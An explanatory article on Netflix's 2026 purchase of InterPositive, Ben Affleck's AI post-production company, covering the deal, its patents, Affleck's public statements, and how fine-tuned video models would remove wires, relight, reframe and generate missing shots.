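# Netflix's purchase of InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI filmmaking company

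## What did Netflix buy?

InterPositive is a Los Angeles company that builds AI tools for post-production, which is the editing, colour, sound and visual effects work done after a film or series is shot. Ben Affleck, the actor and director of *Argo*, founded it in 2022 and kept it out of public view for four years. Netflix announced on 5 March 2026 that it had bought the company.

Netflix bought the whole company rather than licensing its software. It announced in *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers* that InterPositive's entire team would move to Netflix and that Affleck, until then the chief executive, would join as senior advisor. The announcement gave no price. Willkie (2026), the law firm that acted for InterPositive and Affleck, describes the same terms. The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking startup* (2026) reports that Netflix will offer the tools to the filmmakers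 it works with and has no plans to sell them to anyone else.

Along with its staff, InterPositive had its own video model and the footage it had shot on a soundstage to train that model. Fast Company's *Inside the acquisition of the Ben Affleck's AI company by Netflix* (2026) reported that the company had applied for patents on AI filmmaking tools in the United States and abroad under an earlier name, Fin Bone LLC, with Affleck as the inventor. In TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup*, Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, said the software was not yet "fully complete and ready to go" for every production and that Netflix would look for willing films and series to help refine it.

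In the same week, Netflix also signed a first-look deal with Artists Equity, the production company that Affleck runs with Matt Damon. The deal gives Netflix the first chance at the company's new projects. Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) treats this agreement for future films as separate from the purchase of InterPositive.

Reports disagree about how many people moved to Netflix. Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) gives "about a dozen", and Screen Daily gives fewer than 20. The figure of 16 has the best support. The Next Web attributes it to Netflix, and TheWrap, which interviewed Stone, reported "around 16" engineers, researchers, creatives and producers. Kulkarni's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Filmmaking Startup InterPositive* also gives 16, not counting Affleck, and Roseveare's *Netflix acquires Affleck’s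 InterPositive* (2026) gives the same number. These are probably not four independent counts, because trade sites often take such details from one another. Netflix left the number out of its announcement, and its spokesperson declined to discuss the staff with Fast Company. Still, a precise figure attributed to Netflix is better evidence than a round one, and 16 is not far from "about a dozen".

Few of the 16 are publicly known. TheWrap found two of them on LinkedIn. Joe Penna, the chief creative technologist, is a film director who had worked at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Wes Palmer, the creative technology manager, came from Eyeline, Netflix's own visual effects and research unit.

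The main dates run as follows:

- 2022: Affleck founded the company.
- Autumn 2025: Affleck opened the conversation with Netflix executives that led to the sale, according to The Next Web, which credits the trade paper Deadline.
- January 2026: Netflix's forecast for the year already allowed for the purchase, as Netflix (2026) told investors on its April earnings call.
- 5 March 2026: Netflix announced the acquisition.
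- 11 March 2026: Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the terms.
- 31 March 2026: the quarter closed for which Netflix's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report that US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, records one unnamed acquisition, completed that month for about $587 million in cash.
- Mid-July 2026: the press reported that price widely, for instance in The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck's AI venture lands $587m Netflix payday after surprise acquisition* (2026). A few reports, such as mxdwn Movies' *Netflix Pays $587 Million To Purchase Ben Affleck's AI Firm InterPositive* (2026), place the announcement in June; it came in March.
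- 9 October 2026: Netflix released *Animals*, a kidnapping thriller that Affleck directed with some use of AI, as he told Chitwood (2026), in *Ben Affleck on ‘Radically’ Reworking ‘Animals’*.

### How a film gets finished

The purpose of InterPositive's tools is hard to judge without knowing what happens to a shot after it is filmed. For example, in an imaginary thriller, a stunt performer on a safety wire jumps from one rooftop to the next in the last sunlight of the afternoon. The crew films the jump five times.

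That evening an assistant copies the camera files, syncs them with the sound recordings and passes them to the director and the editor. Film crews call this raw footage the dailies, because laboratories used to develop each day's film overnight for the director to watch the next morning. A production's dailies are many times longer than the finished film because they include every take from every angle, even those where somebody stumbled or the light was wrong.

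The editor picks the third take, trims it to four seconds and places it between a shot of the performer running and a shot of the landing. A cloud crossed the sun during that take, so the jump looks colder and flatter than the shots on either side. The framing is too wide, and the scene turns out to need a shot of the performer's feet leaving the ledge, which nobody filmed. Editors have long handled such problems by using a weaker take, cropping the picture and losing some sharpness, or cutting around the gap. If none of that works, the producers can pay to bring the cast and crew back to the roof.

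The next stage is visual effects (VFX), the creation or alteration of images after shooting. Four seconds of film at the usual 24 frames a second has 96 frames, and an artist has to paint the safety wire out of every one. The artist also has to fill in the sky or brickwork behind the wire so that the repair doesn't flicker when the film plays. If the director wants a different skyline too, the artist must separate the performer from the old background, down to the loose hair, and put a new one behind, which is called compositing. The new skyline has to match the light on the performer, the blur from the camera's movement and the slight bending of straight lines that every lens produces. Mismatches like these are often why viewers say an effect looks fake.

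A colourist then works through the film shot by shot, adjusting brightness, contrast and colour until the rooftop sequence seems to happen in a single afternoon. The colourist can warm the cloudy take but cannot easily change the direction of the sunlight, because the shadows (or the lack of them) are already in the picture. Meanwhile, sound editors build the dialogue, effects and music. These stages overlap a good deal, and a difficult effects shot may go back and forth for months. Finally, the production delivers a finished master with its soundtrack and subtitles, and Netflix uses it to make the versions that people stream.

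InterPositive's tools enter this chain at the dailies, which the filmmakers use to train a private AI model for their own film. They then apply the model to individual shots during editing, effects and colour work. In a video that Netflix released with the announcement, quoted by Michigan Public, Affleck lists uses that could help fix the rooftop scene: "remove the wires on stunts, reframe a shot, get a shot you missed". He also mentions shaping the light and improving backgrounds. TheWrap reported that crews can also use the tools while a production is still shooting, on any live-action film or series. The filmmakers still have to shoot footage first, because the film's own model is trained on its dailies.

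### Generative video models

A generative video model is a program that produces video no camera recorded. Well-known examples include OpenAI's Sora, Kling and ByteDance's Seedance. The user types a description, called a prompt, and receives a short clip. The core of the program is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine what picture comes out for a given input. No engineer could choose these numbers by hand, so they are set by a process called training.

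In the most common method, diffusion, engineers add random visual noise to a real clip, like the snow on an untuned television. The model estimates what noise they added. The training software compares the estimate with the true answer and adjusts all the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions of times with different clips and amounts of noise. After training, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a clip that no one filmed. The clip has the regularities of the training footage, such as cloth folding when an arm bends and shadows falling away from the light. Since the training clips come with written captions, the process also ties words to pictures, which lets users steer the result with a prompt.

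Fine-tuning is further training of a general model, called a base model, on a smaller, chosen set of material. Because it starts from the numbers that the first round of training produced, it needs far less footage and computing than building a model from nothing. If engineers fine-tune the base model on the dailies of the rooftop thriller, its output shifts towards that film's actors, locations and lenses, while the general regularities from the first round mostly remain. The result is a production model, a private model for one film or series, which TheWrap's explainer calls a "mini-model".

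The main difference between altering footage and making a clip from a prompt is how much of the picture is already settled. The prompt "a man jumps between two rooftops at dusk" doesn't specify the man's face, the height of the buildings, the lens or the colour of the sky, so the model has to supply them. A second run will usually produce a different man on a different roof. This may not matter for a short clip on social media, but in a feature film the same man has to land in the next shot, in the same jacket, with the sun on the same side.

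Suppose an artist wants only to remove the wire from the third take. The model's inputs include the filmed frames. The artist marks the wire, the model fills the marked strip, and the rest of the picture stays as the camera recorded it. The model can also use the frames just before and after, because the wire swings and brick that it covers in one frame may be visible in the next. The model has very little to make up, and the artist can check its work against real footage of the same wall.

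Commentators tend to sort such software by purpose. *Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?* (Barmack, 2026) distinguishes three categories: generative models such as Sora and Kling, production tools that clean up effects or adjust lighting, and synthetic performances, in which a digital double replaces the actor. InterPositive does the work of a production tool, and Netflix and Affleck present it as one. But a production tool can still generate images, and the tasks on Affleck's list differ greatly in how much a model has to invent. Removing a wire replaces a thin strip of each frame. Adding a new background may replace most of the frame but leave the performer unchanged. Relighting can change nearly every pixel, though people and objects stay where they were.

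No footage exists of the feet leaving the ledge, so a model that supplies the missed shot has to generate the entire picture, using the other takes as a guide to the shoes, the ledge and the evening light. Affleck says in the Netflix video that the technology is not about "generating something from nothing". That is plainly true of the wire, but it is true of the missed shot only in the sense that the model has the rest of the film's footage to work from.

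## Why did Ben Affleck start an AI company?

Affleck explained his reasons in a written statement that Netflix published when it announced the purchase, and at more length in interviews in October 2026. In the statement, he recalls spending much of 2022 watching AI arrive in film production and seeing "how these models came up short". He thought AI tools had to be built from the start to account for lens distortion, light that shifts across a scene, and problems on a shoot that the crew can only partly predict. He also wanted software that used the vocabulary of directors and cinematographers and gave them the consistency and control they would expect. So he gathered a small team and began filming footage on a soundstage to train his own model.

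In the October interviews, Affleck describes first being afraid of AI. The News International's *Ben Affleck drops his bold vision for AI's role in filmmaking* (2026) quotes him telling Bloomberg that he "kind of had a heart attack" and called Matt Damon to say they should make as many films as possible in the next few years, "because we're finished". He told a GQ podcast how he went from that fear to starting a company, according to Europa Press' *Ben Affleck se revela como un entusiasta y experto en inteligencia artificial* (2026). He had liked computers since he was young and grew interested in digital effects as film went digital. He learned the programming language Python, though he disparages the code he writes. He also used his fame to visit Google and OpenAI and ask their engineers what they were working on. He came away thinking that the people building video generators had no experience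 of making films, or of how a camera forms an image in the real world.

Affleck had a second objection, which is missing from the March statement. He told Bloomberg he was uncomfortable that companies had trained most of the available models on the work of his peers, "people I know". He also doubted that this was "a viable business". Both concerns were reasons to use footage that his own company had shot.

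The two accounts fit together only loosely. In the GQ version, very realistic video made with a few keystrokes scared Affleck into thinking Hollywood was finished. It isn't clear that the models behind that video were the ones that "came up short" on lenses and light. The video models that Meta and Google demonstrated in the autumn of 2022 made soft clips a few seconds long, and OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024. Affleck may have seen unreleased work on his visits, but more likely he is telling several years of changing reactions as a single story, as founders often do. Both accounts date from after the sale, and neither is supported by a document from 2022.

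### The company before the sale

The earliest dated records are from 2024. Prosecution Insights' *Training AI Models with Synthetic and Real-World Filmmaking Data* (2026), a page that reproduces US patent office records, lists a provisional application of 7 June 2024 and a full application of 25 November 2024. A provisional application reserves a date for an invention and gives the inventor a year to file the full version. Netflix is now listed as the application's owner. By late May 2026, the examiner had issued a final rejection, finding the claims obvious in light of earlier work, including a patent that Affleck already held.

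Affleck had more success with other filings and held at least four US patents before the sale. Beverly Boy's *10 Things to Know About Ben Affleck's AI Patent Filings*, a marketing article from a video production firm, lists three US patents granted between October and December 2025 and 11 international applications published that December. It omits a fourth US patent, 12,322,036, which covers training with lidar (distance measurements made with a laser) and which the examiner cited against the later application.

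InterPositive's patent lawyers evidently worked fast. Marshall Gerstein's *Patent Strategy Behind a Breakout AI Company* calls the portfolio "accelerated". One patent took less than a year from application to grant, while the examiner on the rejected application typically takes three years and seven months.

The company's legal identity is less clear. Follows (2026) writes in *What does the patent behind Netflix's acquisition of Ben Affleck's AI company* that InterPositive operated under the corporate entity Fin Bone LLC, which Fast Company had described as an earlier name for InterPositive. Yet the patent office granted one of the December 2025 patents to InterPositive, LLC. According to Europa Press, Affleck also told GQ that he used a second company to create the training footage. That company may have been Fin Bone, but he did not name it. The reports on the sale give no registration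 date for either company, so the founding year of 2022 rests on Affleck's word and on press accounts that probably derive from it.

Even less is public about InterPositive's funding. Moneywise's *Ben Affleck says the AI company he just sold to Netflix* states that RedBird Capital Partners, an investment firm, originally backed the company, but gives no source. The claim is plausible because RedBird says it co-founded the production company Artists Equity with Affleck and Damon in 2022. But Affleck also started InterPositive that year, so a reporter could easily have confused the two companies.

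InterPositive had owners other than Affleck, as he told GQ. Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million for Ben Affleck’s AI* (2026) refers to "owners" in the plural, and Variety India's *Netflix could pay as much as $600 million for Ben Affleck's AI* mentions "investors" without naming any. How much they invested, when, and what share each held are unknown, so it is impossible to work out what Affleck personally earned from the sale.

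Joe Penna and Wes Palmer are the only members of Affleck's staff with publicly known roles, and nobody has identified the person who led the engineering. The patents list only Affleck as the inventor, under his legal name, Benjamin Géza Affleck-Boldt. Affleck, who jokes about his Python programming, could be the inventor without having written the code, because US law defines the inventor as whoever conceived the claimed idea. Engineers who only carry it out don't have to be named. Several of the ideas in these filings concern how film crews choose lenses, movement and lighting, which Affleck knows well.

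Affleck has not given a clear public reason for keeping the company secret. Patents explain some of it, because many countries won't protect an invention that its inventor has already made public, but that reason mostly stopped applying once he had filed. Hollywood's hostility to AI probably mattered more. AI was a central issue in the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023, and a famous director with an AI company would have had to defend it on set. The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means when he talks* cites a passage in a 2024 patent application about recruiting "ambassadors" to make AI seem normal to directors, so the company clearly expected resistance.

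Anyone who knew where to look could have discovered the secret several months before the sale. The US patents became public when the patent office granted them. The international applications were published in December 2025, following the usual rule of publication 18 months after the first filing. The trade press seems to have missed them all. No Film School's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Backed Startup Which Promises to Provide AI-Powered Tools*, published on the day of the announcement, said, "Well, that's certainly news we weren't expecting".

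### What Affleck said about AI in public

By then many people knew Affleck as an AI sceptic, largely because of an interview he gave in November 2024 at Delivering Alpha, an investor conference run by the business channel CNBC. Clips of the interview spread widely.

One of his two arguments there was about what AI could not do. Bounding Into Comics' *Is there good and bad AI* reports that he said films would be among the last things for AI to take over completely. He thought the technology could not write anything as great as Shakespeare or match what several actors create together on a set.

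His other argument was that AI would cut the cost of filmmaking. Moneywise quotes him saying it would "disintermediate the more laborious, less creative and more costly aspects of filmmaking", which means cutting out people whose labour stands between a director's idea and the finished picture. Affleck singled out visual effects. "I wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business," he said. Work that used to cost a lot would cost far less, which would "hammer" the field and was already doing so. The A.V. Club also quotes him saying "maybe it shouldn't take a thousand people to render something." Rendering is the computing of an effect's final images, though he seems to have meant effects work in general.

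Both arguments depend on being able to separate the creative part of filmmaking from the laborious part. That is easy for some tasks, since few artists would miss painting a safety wire out of 96 frames. But the artist who puts a new skyline behind the performer also decides how hazy the distance should look and how much evening light should catch the jacket. This work is slow, but it also takes judgment, which Affleck's March 2026 statement calls essential to storytelling. The A.V. Club argues against him that a film contains thousands of small human judgments by skilled crew, and that his talk of "creators" covers only writing, directing and acting, the jobs he has held himself.

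Affleck was still voicing scepticism about AI in early 2026. When the sale became public, No Film School recalled that he had recently gone viral for helping to "tear apart the myth of AI replacing creatives". It interpreted his criticism as aimed at generative video models rather than tools for filmmakers, which would be consistent with starting a company like InterPositive.

Affleck was also one of hundreds of film people who joined the Creators Coalition on AI, Michigan Public reports. The group was set up in late 2025 to discuss how the industry should use the technology. In its founding statement, it calls for "responsible, human-centered innovation" and says it is not rejecting AI entirely. According to Bounding Into Comics, Affleck did not sign up to the Human Artistry Campaign, another prominent effort by artists to set terms for AI.

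### Did his words match his company?

When Affleck spoke at the CNBC conference, he had by his own account been running an AI company for about two years. He had filed the provisional patent application five months earlier, and the full applications followed in the same month as the conference. In the published accounts of the interview, he does not mention any of this. Moneywise places the remarks before he "went public with InterPositive", and the surprise in March 2026 suggests that he still had not told the wider industry by then.

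That matters because he stood to gain if his forecast came true. One of the applications from that November describes a business in which AI firms earn "substantial revenue" by charging film companies a fraction of what they save. The investors in the audience heard a well-known director predict that the cost of visual effects would collapse, and they would have weighed the prediction differently had they known he was building a product to bring it about. Still, Affleck had spent years working toward that outcome, which is decent evidence that he believed his forecast.

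Barmack sees the sale as typical of a pattern in which stars publicly warn that AI could take their jobs while privately investing in it. Affleck only partly fits that pattern. According to accounts of his CNBC interview, he reassured writers and actors but told effects artists that they were in trouble. Anyone who thought he opposed AI had probably seen only the clip about Shakespeare.

InterPositive's work is fairly consistent with what Affleck has said AI cannot do. Its tools work from filmed footage, and nobody has reported that the company built a program to write scripts or make a film from a prompt. The patent filings cover a wider range of uses. Beverly Boy describes one for a consumer phone app that would restyle home videos with packages such as "WW2 epic action movie", though the app would still start with something a person filmed. Patent applicants also tend to claim every use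 they can think of, so the filing is weak evidence that anyone was building the app.

The company's private cost projections went further than Affleck's public remarks. The trade paper Deadline obtained one of the November 2024 applications, and Moneywise repeats its figures. The application projects a saving of "at least 10% to 20%" on below-the-line costs, which cover everything except the writers, directors, producers and leading performers. In a worked example, the tools cut a $32.1 million budget by $7 million, or about 22%. Visual effects would cost about half as much, as Affleck had in effect told CNBC. But the application also projects cuts of 70% for background actors and stand-ins, 40% for set dressing, 40% for extra filming units away from the main location and 30% for the art department. These are estimates the company made while it was looking for customers, not savings measured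 on a film.

In his reported CNBC remarks, Affleck singled out effects artists, but the largest percentage in the application is for background actors. This doesn't strictly contradict his claim that AI can't match an ensemble, since an extra playing a passer-by rarely has to respond to other actors. Still, an extra who heard that actors were safe would have got the wrong idea about the product Affleck was developing.

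His emphasis had changed by the time of the sale. The statement Netflix published is about protecting creativity and doesn't mention savings. In the accompanying video, he promises viewers "more human work". The A.V. Club assumes that he stopped talking about costs because film workers had learned what it meant for them. Another, more ordinary explanation is that his audience had changed. In 2024 he was speaking to investors, who like to hear about falling costs, while in 2026 he needed directors and crews to try the tools. Either way, the 2024 remarks are the better guide to the economic case for InterPositive, because he made them before he had to win over the people whose work it would change.

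## How do InterPositive's tools work?

InterPositive's tools run on a general video model that is trained further in two rounds. The first round uses footage that InterPositive shot on a soundstage, and the second uses the dailies of the film being worked on. This outline comes from Affleck and Netflix. InterPositive has no known technical paper or benchmark, so the finer details have to come from its patents and research on similar systems.

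### Three rounds of training

Affleck gave his fullest technical description on the GQ podcast in October 2026. According to Europa Press, he said he filmed for about eight months with many cameras and a lot of equipment, then used the footage in the last stage of training open models to do specific tasks. Open models are ones that anyone can download, including their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. InterPositive therefore seems to have taken base models that others had built and trained them further.

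Some reports from March 2026 give a different impression. According to TheWrap's explainer, the company said it had built its own model using footage it shot itself. In its news story, TheWrap described a model "trained solely on dailies" from one production. Affleck's later account is more plausible because of the amount of video involved. Ten cameras running for three hours on every working day of those eight months would have recorded about 5,000 hours. Alibaba trained Wan 2.1, an open video model from 2025, on billions of images and videos. Footage from one soundstage would also include few examples of snow, crowds or open sea, and the dailies of a single film are a much smaller collection.

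In the GQ remarks that Europa Press quotes, Affleck doesn't name the open models or say which parts of them his team retrained. The team may well have switched models along the way, because the few open video models that existed in 2022 made short, blurry clips, and those of 2024 and 2025 were far better. The soundstage footage would have stayed useful after a switch, since the team could train each new base model on it. But the footage doesn't replace the material the base model was originally trained on, and whether that model's developers had permission to use that material is a separate question.

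Filmmakers supply the material for the last round of training. "You are building a model from your own material," Affleck says in a passage that Jon Peddie Research quotes. FutureParty reports that a production uploads all its footage. Media companies were also exploring custom models for their own use, potentially for specific productions, according to RightsTech's *Fine-Tuning AI Video Models Getting Early Interest From Film & TV Studios* (2024).

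Training may continue after that. Bloomberg wrote that the tool "learns as it goes", and the rejected patent application reproduced by Prosecution Insights claims a method of updating the model with feedback from a working production. Neither makes clear whether such updates would be limited to one film's model.

Affleck also discussed AI on 30 September 2026 at Screentime, a Bloomberg conference in Los Angeles, which Cheng covered for TheWrap in *Ben Affleck Walks Back Matt Damon's 'Claim' Netflix Demanded Plot Repetition* (2026). The quotes in The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026) include little technical detail. He called AI "another form of computing" and said he had used it for "lots of things" in *Animals*, but preferred not to say which, comparing himself to a magician who would spoil the show by pointing out the hidden rabbit.

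### What the soundstage footage adds

General video models are weak on the film vocabulary that Affleck wanted his tools to use, partly because of the captions on their training videos. A typical caption describes a woman walking down a street but rarely includes that the camera had an 85 mm lens and moved sideways on a track, so the models have few examples from which to learn how those terms relate to the picture.

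InterPositive patented a way to produce the missing captions automatically. Follows, who read the patent, describes a "captioner" model that labels how a crew filmed a shot. The developers start with video clips that already have some description, extract individual frames and convert them into a form the model can process. They then label each frame with cinematic elements such as the focal length of the lens, the camera's angle and movement, and depth of field, which is how much of the picture is in focus. The labels also cover occlusion, where one object partly hides another, and parallax, the way near objects shift faster than distant ones when the camera moves.

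The captioner is probably valuable to InterPositive as a source of training captions, since it makes no pictures on its own. Once a video model has trained on thousands of clips labelled by lens and movement, a filmmaker can ask for a lens or movement and expect the right result. The captioner belongs to an older line of work. *Generative AI for Film Creation* (2025), a survey of the field, traces the first uses of AI in film to tasks such as scene analysis and camera calibration.

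A soundstage also lets a crew change one thing at a time. The crew can film an actor picking up a cup, first with a wide lens and then with a long one, or keep the camera still and move a lamp. In an ordinary film the lens, place and light usually change together, which makes their effects hard to separate in training. Affleck hasn't said that his crew worked this way, but one of the filings Beverly Boy lists is titled "Machine learning model training with parameter variation in filmmaking". His many cameras would also have helped if they recorded the same moment from several positions.

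People performed in this footage, which Deadline, as quoted by FutureParty, described as "visual data created by human actors on a secure soundstage". Affleck's statement for Netflix says the datasets focus on "filmmaking techniques — rather than performances". The two descriptions are compatible if the actors were there mainly to provide something realistic to light and film.

The patent filings describe more than the public statements do. The rejected application describes a system that combines camera settings, shot composition and lighting setups with lidar measurements of distance. The system generates synthetic footage from those measurements, then trains on a mixture of that footage and annotated dailies. Distance is useful because it affects parallax, focus and where shadows fall. Beverly Boy writes that the filings describe using lidar to simulate camera moves and to adjust lighting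 after the shoot. The finished tools may not need lidar. Netflix's announcement doesn't mention it, and a production that relied on it would have to scan its sets as well as film them.

### Why a small dataset can be enough

Fine-tuning uses the same noise-estimating exercise as the original training. In one common version, the software mixes a clip *x* with random noise *ε* to make a spoiled clip *z*:

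*z* = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tε*

Here *t* sets the amount of noise, from 0 for the clean clip to 1 for pure noise. The model receives *z*, *t* and any guidance, such as a caption or the neighbouring frames. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of (*ε* − estimated *ε*)².

Suppose one point in the clip has a brightness of 0.8, the noise there is −0.4, and *t* is 0.5. The spoiled value is 0.2. If the model estimates the noise as −0.2, the squared error is 0.04, and working backwards from that estimate gives a brightness of 0.6. Many newer models estimate the difference between the noise and the clip instead, but the principle is the same. Making a new clip often takes a few dozen steps of noise removal. The software processes all the frames together, which helps keep details such as shadows consistent from one frame to the next.

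Engineers can change every weight during fine-tuning, but they often freeze the original weights and train a small addition. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021. The larger version of Wan 2.1 has about 14 billion weights, many of them in 5,120 by 5,120 grids of about 26 million numbers each. LoRA leaves each grid unchanged and adds the product of two thinner grids, for instance 5,120 by 32 and 32 by 5,120. Together, those two contain 327,680 numbers, or 1.25% as many as the original grid.

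Wan 2.1 has 40 layers, each with eight such grids in the parts that relate pieces of the video to one another and to the caption. Adding thin grids to all 320 means training about 105 million numbers, or roughly 0.75% of the model. The file holding them would be about 210 megabytes, compared with about 28 gigabytes for the full model. A production could keep the smaller file private and use it with a shared base model.

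TheWrap's word "mini-model" would suit a LoRA file, although nobody at InterPositive has said the company uses LoRA. Using LoRA would also help explain Affleck's phrase "deliberately smaller datasets and models". Fine-tuning doesn't shrink the base model, so he may have meant a small LoRA file added to it, or a small base model.

A small dataset can be enough because the dailies only have to supply what is specific to the film. But they contain little information about things the crew never filmed. If every take shows a performer from the front, the production model has to make up the back of the performer's jacket.

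Too much training on too little footage causes overfitting, which means the model copies its examples instead of adapting them. In the rooftop thriller, the same chimney might start appearing on every roof, or someone else might appear in the performer's jacket. Engineers can reduce the risk by stopping the training earlier, using a smaller addition or mixing in other footage. They also test the model on shots they kept out of the training.

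Flicker is harder to avoid in long shots. Wan 2.1 normally makes 81 frames at a time, but the four-second rooftop jump has 96, so an artist would have to process the shot in overlapping pieces and hide the join, where a brick or a strand of hair might suddenly change.

Detail can also be lost because most video models work on a compressed version of the picture to save computing. Wan 2.1 compresses a block of 8 by 8 pixels across four frames, which holds 768 colour values, into 16 numbers, so film grain and fine hair may be lost. Wan 2.1 makes video at up to 720p, while a 4K master has nine times as many pixels per frame. Newer models produce higher resolutions, but a studio still needs to check that the generated parts match the sharpness of the camera footage. If the tool changes only a marked area, the artist can keep the original pixels everywhere else.

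### What each tool has to work out

InterPositive has named the tasks its tools perform but has not published the inputs for each one. The table shows what software for these tasks generally needs, starting with the task that relies least on the model.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | What the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | The shot and a reference shot | The same picture with matching colour | Which differences come from the light or camera and which belong to the scene |
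| Reframing | The shot and a new framing | A tighter, wider or shifted view | Fine detail for a tighter view, or whatever lay outside the frame for a wider one |
| Background replacement | The shot and a picture or description of the new place | The performer in a new setting | The performer's outline, and how the lens and light would treat the new place |
| Relighting | The shot and the desired light | The same action under different light | The shape and material of each surface, and its look without the original light |
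| Missing shot | Other takes and a description or sketch | A new clip | The whole picture and all its movement |

Correcting colour may not require a generative model. A colourist's grade is a set of calculations applied to the recorded pixels, and a program can suggest the settings without redrawing the image, which would leave the grain and the actor's face intact. A video model that redraws the frame could correct more complicated differences, but it might alter the grain and the face. InterPositive hasn't said which method it uses.

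The difficulty of reframing a shot depends on the change. Cropping a 4K frame to half its width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, so the model has to add detail that the camera didn't record. Widening the frame means generating new edges, though another take may show what was there. Moving the camera to a new position is harder still, because it may reveal a wall that was hidden behind the performer. ReCamMaster, a 2025 research system, regenerates a filmed scene along a new camera path. It was trained on about 136,000 videos rendered in a game engine, where several virtual cameras could be placed around the same action.

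Artists already have software for separating a performer from a background, so when they replace the background, the model's main contribution is making the new one look as if the same camera had filmed it. According to a filing quoted by Beverly Boy, productions could "shoot close to home" and still get the look of a distant location. Replacing a location is a far larger change than cleaning up a patch of sky, and it makes the light on the performer more important, since sunlight on a Los Angeles street rarely matches sunlight in Oslo.

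Missing shots also vary. Editors often need an insert, a brief close view of a detail such as the performer's feet leaving the ledge. Beverly Boy reports that the filings list inserts among their targets, along with aerial photography and reshoots. An insert suits a production model fairly well because it is short and the dailies contain the same shoes and ledge. A missing reaction from an actor is much more delicate, since the model would have to generate a performance that nobody gave. The reports on InterPositive's "missing shots" don't specify the limits of what the tool generates.

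Much of the training for these tasks can use footage with a known right answer. To train a model to widen a frame, engineers can crop a real shot and have the model restore the edges. For background work they can hide part of a real wall, and for colour they can tint a good shot. A film's dailies would provide thousands of these examples without anyone labelling them by hand. Affleck told GQ that his team had tied the code for training to the code for running the model, with both aimed at specific tasks. He probably meant this sort of arrangement, although his description is too short to be sure.

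Relighting has no such easy shortcut. Darkening half of a face on a computer doesn't show how a real lamp would have lit it, so engineers need footage of the same face under different lights, which they can film on a soundstage. In 2025, researchers at Netflix's Eyeline unit and academic colleagues presented Lux Post Facto, a system that relights faces in video using a similar approach. They trained an existing video diffusion model on faces filmed under one lamp at a time and on ordinary video of people moving. Lux Post Facto is good evidence that InterPositive's general approach can work for relighting, but not that InterPositive's own tool does it well.

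### A close-up in the wrong light

After the rooftop jump, the director wants to cut to the performer's face. In the wide shot, low orange sunlight comes from the left and leaves the right cheek in shadow. The crew filmed the close-up an hour later, after the sun had dropped behind a building. Its light is bluish and even, so the cut makes it look as if several hours have passed.

A colourist would first try warming the picture and darkening the right side of the face, which might be enough if the shot lasts only a second. But real sunlight from the left would also cast a shadow of the nose across the cheek, and the shadow would move as the head turned. The artist can use a relighting tool to create that shadow.

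The artist gives the tool the three-second, 72-frame close-up, with the wide shot as a lighting reference. The model has to separate the colours of the skin from the light falling on it. The close-up's even light makes this easier because there are few hard shadows to remove. Evening out a harshly lit shot would be harder, since a deep shadow hides the skin underneath.

Next, the model has to place the new light on the face. It needs the depth of the eye sockets and the shape of the nose, and it has to distinguish sweat from dry skin, because sweat shines. A base model would produce a plausible face in sunlight. A production model should be less likely to give the performer somebody else's features if the dailies include footage of that performer in sunlight earlier that day.

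The software then generates the 72 frames, guided by the original close-up. If that guidance is too strong, the blue light stays. Guidance that is too weak lets the light change but might also alter the performer's mouth, slightly changing the half-smile the director chose.

The artist plays the result beside the original and checks the expression, the movement of the nose shadow and the reflections in the eyes, which should now show a bright sun on the left. If the mouth has changed, the artist can't paste the old one back, because it still has the old light. They may instead run the tool again with different settings, or blend only the new shadows over the original face. The colourist then makes the final match with the wide shot.

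Techniques and performances are harder to separate in practice than Affleck's statement suggests. A tool that changes the lighting on an actor's face has to redraw part of the performance. A studio could check whether the tool preserves the actor's expression by tracking points on the lips and eyelids before and after the change, but neither Netflix nor InterPositive has released such a test.

### How the tools compare with prompts and conventional effects

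Elizabeth Stone of Netflix told TheWrap that the tools differ from "text to video prompts" and that tailoring them to one production gives filmmakers control and consistency that are hard to get from other AI models. Her claim is plausible for the reasons already given, but she works for the buyer. No Film School still hadn't seen the tools in action when it published *Ben Affleck’s AI Startup Reportedly Cost Netflix $600 Million* in March 2026, after the price had leaked. No public test compares them with a rival on the same shots.

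Text prompts are an awkward way to specify a shot. *Video Production with Generative AI*, an article in a film and television engineering journal, argues that people using video generators need to know the basics of cinematography to get what they want. MovieLabs, a technology venture backed by the big Hollywood studios, has helped develop a shared vocabulary of film terms for this purpose. These terms help specify the lens and camera move, but they don't give a general model details such as what a character's jacket looked like in the previous scene. A production model can get those details from the dailies.

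However, the contrast with prompt-based generators has become less sharp. Many generators now accept pictures and video as well as text. Runway's Aleph, released in July 2025, edits footage the user supplies. It can relight a scene, remove an object or produce another camera angle from a written instruction, without training on the film. Directors also mix filmed and generated footage. *ANCESTRA*, a 2025 short film by Eliza McNitt, combines live-action scenes with sequences from Google's Veo video model, according to Google DeepMind's *Behind “ANCESTRA”*.

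InterPositive's strongest technical argument is therefore consistency across a whole film. For a single shot, a few reference pictures may work just as well, and the artist can start at once. A production model takes time and computing to train, and it can't include scenes that the crew hasn't filmed yet. It should be worth training when a film has hundreds of shots with the same actors and places, because the artist doesn't have to supply the references again for each one. The advantage could shrink as general models get better at using long reference clips. A production would also need another round of training to benefit from a new base model.

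Conventional effects have the advantage of exact control. If an artist has built the performer's head and the sun in a 3D program, a director can have the sun moved ten degrees without changing anything else. The artist can return to the file a month later and get the same picture. A generative tool usually delivers finished pixels, and running it again to move one shadow may also alter the hair. But the 3D version can take days of skilled work, and the artist may still struggle to make it look real, while a video model often produces natural-looking skin and light with little effort.

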